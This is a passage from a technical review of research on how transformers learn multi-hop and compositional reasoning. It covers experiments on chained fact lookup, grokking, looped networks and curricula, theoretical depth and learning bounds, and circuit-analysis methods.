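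There are 20 × 20 × 100 = 40,000 possible two-hop questions. After training on half of them, the networks answered 99.9% of the held-out ones correctly. Training on 20,000 three-hop questions gave an accuracy of only 2.5%, compared with about 1% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 94.6% with 200,000 three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, it was 6.3% after training on one million and 100% after training on two million.

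Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. They tested only three chain lengths, which is few for establishing exponential growth, and they did not look for the smallest number of two-hop questions that would work. In a smaller version with 250 people and 10 relations, learning three hops took 5 times as many questions as the two-hop training set contained, and four hops took 20 times as many. The requirement also grew in a pre-trained GPT-2 and in larger networks of up to 770 million weights.

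The networks were not simply memorising answers. The number of possible questions grew even faster than the number needed for training, so the successful training sets covered 50% of the possible two-hop questions, 25% of the three-hop ones and 12.5% of the four-hop ones. A network trained on two million four-hop questions that can answer the other 14 million must be combining facts, and these chains use only 8,000 different ones.

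To find out why longer chains need so much data, Yao and colleagues kept the chain at four hops but varied the number of relations allowed in the first two. The base amount of 20,000 questions was enough with one relation for each of those hops, but the number needed rose rapidly as they allowed more. They conclude that longer chains need more data mainly because there are more combinations of relations, rather than more facts in each chain. The experiment does not fully separate these explanations, because if the first two relations never change, the network can learn them as a single jump from each person to someone two hops away, which leaves three lookups instead of four.

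### Finding the lookups inside the network

Yao and colleagues then examined the network that had learned to answer four-hop questions from two million training questions. They trained probes to identify the person reached at each hop from the network's activations. The probes could identify all four people at the last position of the prompt, but their accuracy was low at other positions.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers patched activations between pairs of questions that differed in the person reached at one particular hop. They measured how much each patch lowered the probability of the correct answer. Changing the person at the first hop had the largest effect in the first layer and little effect in later layers. Changing the person at the second hop had an effect mainly in the second and third layers, and later hops depended on later layers. This is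 good evidence that the network looked up the people one after another.

Shallow networks had trouble with longer chains, in line with a lower bound on depth that the researchers also proved. On the smaller dataset, accuracy on two hops was 31% with two layers and 96% with three. On three hops, it was 55% with three layers and 100% with four. On four hops, it was 83% with four layers and 95% with five.

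These results show that a transformer can chain lookups, but not that it can use one fact at several depths. Every question started in the bottom level, so each fact had a fixed place in the chain. For example, a fact about someone in the second level was useful only at the second hop. A network could therefore have learned a separate set of lookups for each hop and still scored 100%.

### Teaching short chains first

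The researchers also tested whether shorter chains help a network learn longer ones. For the four-hop task, they added 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, and for the three-hop task they added only the two-hop questions. In mixed training, the network saw all lengths from the start. In curriculum training, it started with two-hop questions, and the researchers added longer ones in later stages. Both methods used the same data and total number of training steps.

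| Questions of the target length | 3 hops: alone | 3 hops: mixed | 3 hops: curriculum | 4 hops: alone | 4 hops: mixed | 4 hops: curriculum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 8.3% | 35.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 9.4% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 11.2% | 96.3% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 36.1% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% | 38.7% | 100% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | – | 6.3% | 7.2% | 100% |
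| 2,000,000 | – | – | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the curriculum, the network needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Including the shorter questions, the total was 232,000, about a ninth as many. Mixed training barely helped on four hops in this dataset, but it helped in the smaller one, where it reached 99.8%, compared with 9.2% at the same size without the shorter questions. Even with the curriculum, the network needed more questions for four hops than for three.

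Patching at different stages of training suggests why the order mattered. In the network trained only on four-hop questions, the lookups for the first three hops appeared at about the same time, after roughly 17,000 training steps. Under the curriculum, the first lookup formed during the first stage, and later ones built on it.

Thomm and colleagues' networks might therefore have benefited more from learning the sub-tasks first than they did from learning them mixed with the composite task, although a two-hop question is much more similar to a longer chain than copying is to PEN.

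### Grokking and facts that training never combines

Earlier work had found that transformers could learn two-hop recall, but only for some facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. They trained the network on every fact individually, and also on two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts. This section refers to the facts in those questions as *practised* and to the other 5%, which the network saw only on their own, as *isolated*.

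An eight-layer network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never scored above 9.2% on new two-hop questions about practised facts. Its accuracy on these questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, a kind of late generalisation called *grokking*. On questions about isolated facts, the network showed no sign of success even after two million steps.

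Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to the number of items each solution must store. Training included 273,600 two-hop questions, so a network that memorised everything would need 313,600 entries. A network that chained lookups would need at most 80,000, with one copy of each fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. The network memorises first because memorising is quick to learn. Training also includes *weight decay*, a pressure towards small weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less.

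If this account is right, the network should generalise sooner when training has more two-hop questions per fact, and it did in the experiments. With 18 questions per practised fact, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. Stronger weight decay also sped up generalisation. Adding entities while keeping the same ratio of questions to facts made little difference.

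The account also explains the failure on isolated facts. Training rewards the network for storing a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only if some two-hop question uses that fact as the second hop, and no training question uses isolated facts this way. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, there were enough training questions to cover the facts in the positions where the test used them.

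### Why the second hop fails

Wang and colleagues tested questions whose two facts came either both from the practised set or both from the isolated set. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also tested questions with one fact from each set. After much more training, the network learned to answer questions with an isolated fact in the first hop and a practised fact in the second, but it consistently failed when the isolated fact came second.

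They then removed some facts from the second hop of the training questions but kept them in the first. The network failed on new questions that needed those facts second, while its other answers were unaffected. Practice with a fact in the first hop did not carry over to the second. In another experiment, they removed all the single facts and trained only on two-hop questions. The network still learned to answer new questions about practised facts, but it took much longer.

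Ye and colleagues found that the bridge entity could be read from the network's activations before the network could reason with it. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the network's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer to see which word scores highest. This recovered the bridge entity for 92.1% of practised facts while the network was still memorising. In a stricter test, they moved the activation for the bridge entity from one question into another and checked whether the network applied the second question's last relation to it. The network almost never did so until it had begun to generalise.

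Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same asymmetry and proposed a more specific mechanism. When the network learns the single fact that Robert's teacher is Emma, the lower layers look up Emma and the upper layers only turn the result into the output word, so the upper layers are not trained to look up Robert's teacher. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive a vector for Robert and have to do that lookup themselves. They can do so if a two-hop training question has used the fact as its second hop.

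To test this, the researchers tried to predict the final layer's activations from the fifth layer's with a simple linear formula. The formula worked almost perfectly for single facts but less well for two-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers do more computation for two-hop questions. In a more direct test, the researchers continued training only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presenting each entity and relation as activations instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions improved substantially, although this extra training contained no two-hop questions. This is stronger evidence than the linear fit because the training supplied the practice that was missing according to the explanation.

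### Two changes to the training data

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, proposed a simpler remedy. Ordinary training doesn't require the vector that leads the network to output "Robert" to resemble the one it forms when it reads "Robert". Their *identity bridge* adds training examples in which the input and the answer are the same bridge entity. Networks trained on these examples and on single facts could answer two-hop questions without having seen any in training.

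Accuracy was nearly perfect with only one first-hop relation, but fell steadily as the number rose to nine. Lin and colleagues' analysis of a simplified one-layer model suggests why. The fact about Robert makes "Robert" raise the score of "Emma", and the identity example makes "Robert" raise its own score. "Jennifer" also has to raise the score of "Robert". Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, favours solutions in which different inputs share the same structure, so "Jennifer" comes to raise the score of "Emma" as well.

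The model has then linked Jennifer directly to Emma, without first looking up Robert. This shortcut is enough if Jennifer has only one possible two-hop answer, but if she has nine, a direct link doesn't determine which one answers the question. GPT-2's accuracy declined along with the one-layer model's, which suggests that GPT-2 used a similar shortcut. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights helped on the harder versions and brought the vector for "Jennifer's instructor" closer to the vector for "Robert".

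The researchers found signs of the same shortcut in larger pre-trained models fine-tuned on single facts. If a model answered a two-hop question correctly, a prompt that left out the middle relation also tended to make the correct answer more likely. For example, a prompt about the city where a novel "was born" made the author's birthplace more likely, though it did not mention the author.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the two-hop training questions about practised facts but presented each single fact in two forms, the usual one and one with a placeholder token in front. The placeholder moved the fact's entity and relation to the positions used for the second hop. With this change, an ordinary eight-layer network learned to answer all the two-hop questions about isolated facts in a dataset of 200 entities and 20 relations.

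Several parts of the training were necessary:

- When only the isolated facts appeared after the placeholder, the network did not learn to combine them. The practised facts had to appear in that format too.
- When only some of the isolated facts appeared after the placeholder, the network succeeded on only part of the test.
- Without two-hop training questions, it failed on practised and isolated facts alike. Replacing the placeholder examples with an identity bridge did not help.

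The second-hop failure therefore depends on module coverage and is not an absolute limit of ordinary transformers. An isolated fact became usable once training showed it in the right position and connected that format to practised facts. Venuto and Venuto only hypothesise about how this connection works inside the network. They tested two hops, and on the larger dataset of 2,000 entities their network improved more slowly and did not reach full accuracy within the training time.

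### Running the same layers again

A more direct remedy is to share weights across layers. A *looped* or *recurrent-depth* transformer runs the input through a block of layers, then sends the result through the same block again. A fact stored in that block is available on every pass, so the network doesn't need a second copy. For this to work, the first pass has to output the vector for Robert in a form that the block can use on the next pass.

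Zhang and colleagues changed their eight-layer network so that the last four layers had the same weights as the first four. They measured how closely the vector for the bridge entity in the fifth layer resembled the vector for the same entity in the first layer, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The similarity was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one. The looped network also answered most of the questions on which the ordinary network failed:

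| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network, artificial facts | Looped network, artificial facts | Looped network, facts from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Practised | Practised | Succeeds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves late in training | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Practised | Isolated | Fails | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails | 0.84 | 0.66 |

These scores are for GPT-style networks. LLaMA-style networks scored lower when both facts were isolated, at 0.54 on artificial facts and 0.62 on facts from Wikidata, an online database. The researchers tested only two hops and repeated the layers only once, so their results do not show whether the benefit extends to longer chains.

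Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested both isolated facts and longer chains. They trained a four-layer block on data like that of Wang and colleagues. With one pass through the block, the network failed completely on two-hop questions about isolated facts. With two passes it had some success, and with four it learned faster. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two passes through the block, failed no matter how long it trained. So the benefit came from sharing the weights and not just from the extra computation.

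The looped network learned in three stages. It first fitted its training data, then generalised to new questions about practised facts, and after much more training generalised to questions about isolated facts. Sharing weights made the last stage possible.

For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and 10 relations, with a curriculum that added one hop whenever accuracy reached 95%. Networks that made eight passes in training learned chains of up to 16 hops, while those that made a varying number of passes learned chains of more than 20 hops. One of the latter took over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but relatively few more to reach 19 hops.

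This experiment's data requirement was very different from the one Yao and colleagues found. The researchers supplied 15,000 questions at each length, even though each extra hop multiplied the number of possible questions by ten. We would expect this from a network that has learned one lookup and repeats it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the facts differed and the looped networks trained for far longer.

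The looped networks could also solve longer chains than any in their training if they made more passes at test time. Networks trained on chains of up to 12 hops could handle 14 hops if they had made six passes in training, and 19 if they had made eight. Too many passes reduced accuracy, a problem the researchers call *overthinking*. The correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor peaked and then declined with further passes. These long chains used practised facts, and the test of isolated facts had only two hops, so the experiments did not test whether a network can chain many isolated facts.

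### What long training adds

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether grokking is the moment when a network discovers how to reason. They trained a network with shared weights and tracked the bridge entity with the logit lens. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps but took a million to answer questions about isolated facts reliably.

He and colleagues then added training questions that used each isolated fact in both hops. With these additions, a network learned to answer held-out questions about those facts within 300,000 steps, and every correct answer passed through the bridge entity, as in the network that had trained for longer. They conclude that the network learns the procedure early, from the practised facts, and that further training gradually extends it to the isolated facts. Long training would then substitute for missing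 two-hop questions, but it would require a lot of computation.

When the added questions used the isolated facts only in the second hop, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers. The researchers call this "fake" grokking, since the network seems to reach its answers in another way. The logit lens could miss a bridge entity stored in an unfamiliar form, so this result alone doesn't prove that the network skipped the first lookup. However, the network was also worse than the others at combining new facts with old ones.

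The test with new facts also shows a limit of weight sharing. The researchers fine-tuned their networks on 2,000 new single facts, alongside old facts and two-hop questions about them. The networks that used the bridge entity could often use a new fact in the first hop immediately. They failed when the new fact was in the second hop, even though they had found the right bridge entity. If both hops had used exactly the same lookup, a new fact should have worked in either position. The vector for a bridge entity may have been close enough to the input vector to retrieve facts after long training, but not close enough for one the network had just learned.

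### Boolean circuits and exact intermediate results

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, avoided this problem by making each intermediate result an exact token. Their task was to evaluate logical expressions, such as "((1 or 0) and (not 0))", so it tested calculation on the input rather than recall from weights. On the first pass, their network replaces "(1 or 0)" with 1 and "(not 0)" with 1. On the second, it evaluates "1 and 1" and gets 1. The network stops when no parentheses remain.

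The version for logical expressions has only 280 weights. The researchers trained it on expressions with one or two levels of nesting and tested it on 3 to 30 levels, with 100 expressions at each level. Nine of ten training runs produced an exact solution, and the resulting networks scored 100% at every level. Similar networks also scored 100% on arithmetic and on operations over lists.

Sharing weights was not enough to produce this result. On logical expressions, where guessing gives 50%, standard looped transformers scored at least 98% with two levels of nesting but only 50% to 61% with three, even though they had the same training examples and the researchers specified how many passes to make. Kohli and colleagues' looped networks did extend to longer chains, but they had been trained on chains of many more than two hops.

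The tiny network succeeded because its design supplied much of the procedure. It counted parentheses to find the innermost expressions, kept attention within each one, and wrote the result back as a token. It still had to learn which symbols to count, how to route information and what each operation does. The design requires full parentheses and does not directly support procedures such as long addition, where a carry can pass through the whole calculation. The network's success shows that a learned operation can work at any depth when its output has the same form as its input, but it does not show that an ordinary looped transformer will learn such a solution.

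### A shortcut and a loop on the same task

*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compared BERT with ALBERT, a version of BERT whose layers share their weights. The models had to follow a chain of operations on a triangle. In the simplest version of the task, each operation either flips the triangle along one axis or leaves it unchanged. If a is "flip", b is "a, then flip" and c is "b, then flip", then b leaves the triangle unchanged and c flips it. The models received the definitions in shuffled order and had to work out every value.

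The researchers trained BERT and ALBERT on chains of four definitions and tested them on chains of six. Both networks learned the first four values. ALBERT could extend the chain, but BERT was at chance on the fifth and sixth values. The researchers then trained the networks on flips along a second and third axis. ALBERT learned these faster than it had learned flips along the first axis. BERT benefited less, and one of its four runs failed to learn the new flips.

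In smaller versions of the two models, the attention patterns also differed. ALBERT attended mainly to the previous definition in the chain, which is consistent with a loop that updates one value at a time. In later layers, BERT focused much of its attention on a single token in the first definition, which suggests a shortcut. The researchers note that these patterns do not prove that ALBERT runs a loop, and that proving it would require intervening on the network.

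Neither BERT nor ALBERT could reliably combine sets of operations it had learned separately. Redman and colleagues trained the small versions of both models on one set after another, then tested them on chains that mixed the sets. On the fifth value, ALBERT scored about 35%, slightly above chance. Its accuracy rose to nearly 60% when the later training included some examples from earlier sets. An ALBERT trained on mixed chains from the start reached 85%. BERT showed a similar pattern.

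Finally, they introduced chains that joined each new set of operations to the earlier ones. ALBERT then did almost as well as when it trained on mixed chains from the start, but BERT still fell short, apparently because its early shortcut persisted. Both models read the whole input at once instead of predicting the next token, and the task was small and artificial, so the experiment does not show how current language models would behave. Within this task, shared weights helped ALBERT extend a chain of familiar operations, but it needed examples that joined the separate sets to combine them well.

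## What has been proved about learning compositions

Proofs about composition address two questions. The first is representation, or whether any weights let a transformer of a given size compute the composition correctly. The second is learning, or whether gradient descent can find such weights from a feasible number of examples. The answers can differ, as on the pointer-following task PEN, where Thomm and colleagues' network could represent a solution but needed a great deal of data to learn it.

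### Two hops are too many for one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer can't reliably combine two functions if the functions have enough possible inputs. The prompt lists both functions as facts, such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", then asks for the profession of John's mother. If each function has n possible inputs and n possible outputs, the layer must make errors whenever

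H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

where H is the number of heads, d is the number of entries in each head's output, and p is the number of bits used for each entry.

The proof replaces the layer with three people. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier knows the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. If the question is what John's mother does for a living, Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen matters, so she has to send the whole list of professions, which takes n log₂ n bits.

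An attention head outputs a weighted average, which is a sum with d entries divided by one total. Faye's facts contribute only to these d + 1 numbers, so H heads can carry at most H(d + 1)p bits from her to Xavier. If this limit is less than n log₂ n, at least two lists of professions produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which is correct.

For example, a layer with 12 heads, 64 entries per head and 16-bit numbers can carry 12,480 bits, which is too few once there are about 1,220 people. With 2,000 people, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 14%, averaged over all functions and questions. This lower bound never exceeds a third, so the theorem does not show that one layer can do no better than guessing.

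A second layer removes this obstacle because it can search for Helen once the first layer has found her, much as an induction head does. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper transformers have a similar weakness, but this proof does not cover them. A separate result applies to transformers with any number of layers. If an unproved assumption about how much memory certain problems need is correct, these transformers cannot do some of the computations behind long multiplication and logic puzzles when the inputs are large enough.

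### Sixteen hops in a few layers

A transformer can follow a long chain with far fewer than one layer per hop if the input contains all the links. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that log₂ k + 2 layers, rounding the logarithm down, are enough for k-hop induction, the chained version of match-then-copy. This gives two layers for one hop, the same as an induction head, and six for 16 hops.

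The saving comes from following links at every position at once. Suppose that A points to B, B points to C, and so on up to Q, which is 16 hops from A. In the first layer, every item's position finds the next item. In each later layer, every position looks at the item it has reached and copies whatever that item's position has reached, which doubles the distance. A's position goes through these stages:

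| Layer | Where A's position looks | What it copies | Hops from A |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | A's own link | B | 1 |
| 2 | B's position | C | 2 |
| 3 | C's position | E | 4 |
| 4 | E's position | I | 8 |
| 5 | I's position | Q | 16 |

This example needs five layers instead of six because the links are already in a convenient form. In k-hop induction, the network also has to find the links in a sequence of tokens.

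Doubling works for any set of links, and every layer after the first does the same kind of lookup. But it does not visit the items in order. A's position never holds D, the result of the third hop, so a researcher who probed that position for D could wrongly conclude that the network had not learned to follow the chain. The transformers that Sanford and colleagues trained succeeded at about the depth the theory predicts, and their inner workings resembled the doubling construction.

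Sanford and colleagues also proved that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k if the network's width stays well below the length of the input. The limit on width is needed because their model allows any calculation at a single position, so a network wide enough to hold the whole input there would need only one layer.

This lower bound depends on the *one-versus-two-cycle conjecture*, which is about computers that exchange messages in rounds and can each hold only a small part of a graph. Together they must tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2. The conjecture is that the number of rounds they need must grow with log N. Sanford and colleagues showed that such computers can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its layers. A transformer that solved the task with fewer layers than the bound would therefore let the computers tell the rings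 apart in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows.

### Why another bound is linear

Yao and colleagues proved a lower bound that seems to conflict with doubling, since it grows in proportion to k itself. For questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", they assume that the attention weights do not depend on which person the question names. For some sets of relations, the number of layers L must then satisfy

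L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where d is now the width of the network.

The proof relies on the relations coming before the name, so the network processes them without any information about who the person is. Information about the relations can reach the last four tokens only through the attention heads, which carry at most 4LpdH bits in total. Those bits must be enough to work out the answer for any person. Yao and colleagues constructed two relations that produce at least 1.5^k different functions when chained k times, and telling that many functions apart takes more than k/2 bits.

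Doubling violates the assumption about attention. In the example, A's position attends to B, C, E and I because A's links lead there, and a question about another item would require attention to other positions. Doubling also uses a position for every item, where the network can compute that item's longer jumps in advance. Yao and colleagues' questions contain only the relations and one name, so they have no such positions. The two results therefore apply to different tasks and different kinds of attention.

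Yao and colleagues see no obvious way that letting attention depend on the person would help with their task, but they leave open whether the bound holds without the assumption. They note that an earlier proof by Chen, Peng and Wu doesn't rely on the assumption, but it applies only to a more complicated task in which each function takes two inputs.

The linear bound is also far too weak to explain their experiments. Their standard network had 12 heads and a width of 768. With 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only for chains of more than 1.2 million hops. In practice, two layers were not enough even for two hops. That failure might come from training or from a limit on representation that this proof does not capture.

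### A task where partial knowledge barely helps

In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang and colleagues turn from representation to learning. Their task of alternating hidden and given rearrangements, or permutations, is called *k-fold composition*. With π₁ to πₖ for the hidden permutations, σ₁ to σₖ for those in the input, and x for the starting item, one of N, it is:

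answer = σₖ(πₖ(… σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) …)).

Wang and colleagues compare this to combining what a text states with what the reader already knows. If a text says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, the reader must know that quarterbacks play football to work out when John plays.

When k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the task by doubling. The difficulty is in learning the hidden permutations from full-length chains. Suppose a learner guesses all of them, and its guess for πᵢ is right for aᵢ of the N items. A formula in the paper implies that its accuracy, averaged over random inputs, exceeds the chance level of 1/N by

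((N − 1)/N) × ∏ (aᵢ − 1)/(N − 1),

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all k hidden permutations.

With N = 5 and k = 16, a learner that gets two of the five items right in every hidden permutation beats chance by about two in ten billion. If it gets 15 of the permutations completely right but only one item right in the last, it does no better than chance. As with parity, training on final answers therefore gives almost no sign of progress until nearly everything is right.

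### What the statistical-query bound covers

Wang and colleagues turned this observation into a lower bound for *statistical-query* learners. Each query returns the average of some quantity over the whole distribution, which may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ, and the learner has no access to individual examples. If every example is a full-length chain, the learner needs either a number of queries that grows exponentially with k or a tolerance that shrinks exponentially with k. Averages over m examples are typically off by about 1/√m, so an exponentially small tolerance requires exponentially many examples.

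The bound does not depend on layers or attention, so it also applies to larger or differently designed networks. Gradient descent roughly fits the proof's model of learning because each update is an average over examples. But Wang and colleagues call the connection heuristic because the proof allows the errors in the answers to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas sampling errors are random.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) point out in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a similar lower bound for parity holds for gradient descent on the full distribution but not for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small sample for each update. Stochastic gradient descent can learn parity efficiently if it starts from specially designed weights.

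About kN of the k-fold examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to identify the hidden permutations, so a learner with unlimited computing time could find them by testing every possibility. The bound therefore concerns how hard the permutations are to find. It describes how this difficulty grows with k and does not set a practical limit for short chains, so it does not conflict with Yao and colleagues' success on four hops.

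### Learning one layer at a time

Wang and colleagues' curriculum avoids the exponential bound by including shorter chains. For k = 16, it has five stages, with chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops. Each hop is one hidden permutation and the input permutation that follows it. The short chains can start at any step, so training covers every hidden permutation. Each stage of training takes one gradient step on the attention weights and one on the output weights.

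In the first stage, each answer depends on only one hidden permutation. The input permutations from the other steps are random and unrelated to the answer, so their effects cancel out in the average gradient. The remaining gradient directs attention to the item that the hidden permutation selects. The first layer learns all k hidden permutations this way.

In the second stage, every position already holds its one-hop result, so the second layer only has to learn to look up the position that this result indicates, which gives two hops. Each later layer does the same with jumps twice as long. Wang and colleagues proved that about k⁴N⁶ examples per stage are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is about a billion for k = 16 and N = 5.

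The layers also learn in order when training mixes all the lengths from the start. Until a layer is trained, it spreads its attention evenly and passes on no useful signal, so later layers have nothing to learn from.

Wang and colleagues tested the curriculum on a five-layer transformer with k = 16 and N = 5. The error on chains of each length fell to zero after the corresponding stage, and the network eventually learned the 16-fold task perfectly. A four-layer transformer with k = 8 also learned its task perfectly from mixed data.

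In these networks, each layer reuses what the previous layers learned from shorter chains, but the researchers built in much of the structure. They fixed the value matrices, which determine what each head copies and where it puts the result. They also gave each chain length its own output weights, which read from the layer meant to handle that length. The answers to two-hop chains therefore train the second layer directly, much like the extra outputs that helped Thomm and colleagues' smaller network learn PEN. An ordinary network would have to learn which layer should do what.

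In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues removed most of this help. They trained a standard transformer on 100,000 examples, split evenly between chains of one, two and four hops, and it learned the four-hop task, whereas a transformer trained only on four-hop chains did not. This is better evidence about ordinary training, although it covers only short chains.

### Training on the intermediate results

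Like shortening the chain, showing intermediate results during training can get around such bounds. Wies and colleagues proved that some tasks that no efficient algorithm can learn from final answers alone become learnable this way.

The main example is the parity of an unknown half of d input bits. With 32 bits, the answer depends on 16 of them. The training sequence gives the parities of eight pairs, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight, and finally of all 16 bits, which makes 15 labels including the answer. The network learns to predict these labels in order, seeing the correct earlier labels during training and using its own predictions during testing.

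This helps because each label depends on only two earlier values, while the final answer, learned without the other labels, depends on 16. In their theorem, the resources needed for learning grow exponentially with the number of values that a label depends on, so they stay polynomial in d when that number is two. Errors also accumulate slowly, because the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates for the separate labels. An error rate of 0.1% on each of the 15 labels gives at most a 1.5% chance of a wrong final answer.

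The same argument extends to any function computable in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute such a function, and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length. If the training sequence includes the output of every gate, each output again depends on just a few earlier values. Without the intermediate outputs, some of these functions are impossible to learn in polynomial time if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

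The proof covers a simple recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, not a transformer, so Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT on parity. It learned the 32-bit task easily when trained with the intermediate labels, but showed no learning without them after more than two million training steps.

In both the proof and the experiment, however, the labels show which values to compute and in what order, so the network has to learn each small step but not how to divide up the task. The number of labels for parity also grows with d, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number would give a similar advantage.

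### A theorem about learners that memorise

Thomm and colleagues asked how much data a network may need even when one example contains all the information needed. They proved that there are series of learning problems on which a network that memorises its examples needs more data than an ideal learner, by a factor that can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem size.

The proof begins with a logical formula that has exactly one satisfying assignment of true and false values. The training set contains only this formula, labelled as satisfiable. In the test, the learner must give the value of each variable in the solution. One example is enough for an ideal learner, which solves the formula, stores the solution and uses it to answer every question.

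If a learner could always find the solution in polynomial time, anyone could solve such formulas quickly by training the learner and reading the variables from its output. That would contradict the widely held assumption that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions are easy to check. If the assumption holds, any learner that always succeeds must take more than polynomial time, either in training or in producing answers.

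The theorem converts this need for time into a need for data by assuming that the network memorises each example after a constant number of passes and then learns nothing more from it. The total training time is then roughly the number of examples multiplied by the time for one pass. If solving the formula takes 10¹² operations and one pass takes 10⁶, the network would need about a million examples just to have enough training time. A network much larger than it needs to be to answer the questions could use fewer examples, since each pass would do more work.

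The extra examples don't need to contain new information. The proof lets a separate program generate them from the original formula, as long as the program runs for too little time to solve it. A network that kept learning from repeated passes over one example could train for just as long without more data. The grokking experiments showed that networks can improve long after they have memorised their training data, so the assumption is doubtful for at least some composition tasks.

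In the version with formulas, the test questions also differ in kind from the training questions. Thomm and colleagues therefore built a second version in which training and test examples come from the same distribution. Each example contains a message, an encrypted text and the public key, and the learner must decide whether the text is an encryption of the message. One example is enough in principle because the public key determines the secret key. But a learner that succeeded quickly would break RSA, a widely used encryption method that the proof assumes is secure.

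The theorem applies to problems where finding the solution takes an enormous amount of computation. PEN is not one of them, since Thomm and colleagues' search program found a solution among a vast number of possibilities by making small improvements. They nevertheless present PEN as confirming the theory, because the program needed much less data than the transformer.

They also suggest that the theorem becomes more relevant when a network has many primitives to choose from, as it would after training on general text, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. But the search for PEN shows that a large number of combinations is not enough to make a problem hard. The difficulty also depends on whether partly correct combinations give better answers, which they do in PEN but hardly at all in the k-fold task.

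The k-fold bound also does not explain why PEN required so much data to learn. After writing one answer word, the network needs the same three steps to find the next, however long the chain is, and none of those steps uses a hidden permutation. The other theorems here do not explain it either.

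## Looking for shared components inside trained models

In the learning experiments, researchers infer reuse from how fast networks learn and what they get right. They can also look inside a trained network for a part that does the same job in several tasks.

### What would count as evidence

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections responsible for some behaviour. Researchers often check a circuit by *ablation*, which means removing a component, for example by setting its output to zero, and seeing what the network can no longer do.

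Suppose a network can do both PEN and its sub-task Pointer Execution, and one attention head does the matching in both. Three observations would support this:

1. The head is active in both tasks whenever the network has to find a match.
2. Removing the head damages both tasks but spares tasks that need no matching, such as copying.
3. Transplanting the head's output changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. In the list "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql", suppose the head has found ab4fq during Pointer Execution. If researchers copy its output into a run on PEN, the network should write wv7ql, the word to the right of ab4fq.

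The first observation is weak evidence on its own, because some components are used on almost every input. They may recognise words, keep track of positions or prepare the output, and two tasks with the same vocabulary and answer format will share them even if the network solves each task differently. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in comparing two tasks with yes-or-no answers. The shared components could be weighing the evidence or just producing the answer.

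Removal has a similar weakness, since a network that can't recognise words will fail at everything. The second observation therefore needs a task the network can still do after the removal. A transplant is the most specific test because the algorithm predicts one particular new answer, which general damage is unlikely to produce.

### Separable parts in small networks

Lepori and colleagues tested whether networks split a single composite task into separate parts. In one version, a network saw four images and had to pick the odd one out. In three images, one shape was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. The network could learn one subroutine for "inside" and another for "touching", or a single template for the combination.

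To test for structural compositionality, the researchers froze the trained weights, searched for a small subset that could detect "inside" but not "touching", and removed it to see which ability got worse by more. They applied this method to two image networks without attention and to BERT-Small, a four-layer transformer that had to pick out sentences with errors such as a plural verb after a singular subject.

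Most results went in the expected direction, but the separation was often incomplete. One image network that learned to tell whether shapes were touching and how many there were used a compact part of the network for touching, but its counting was more spread out.

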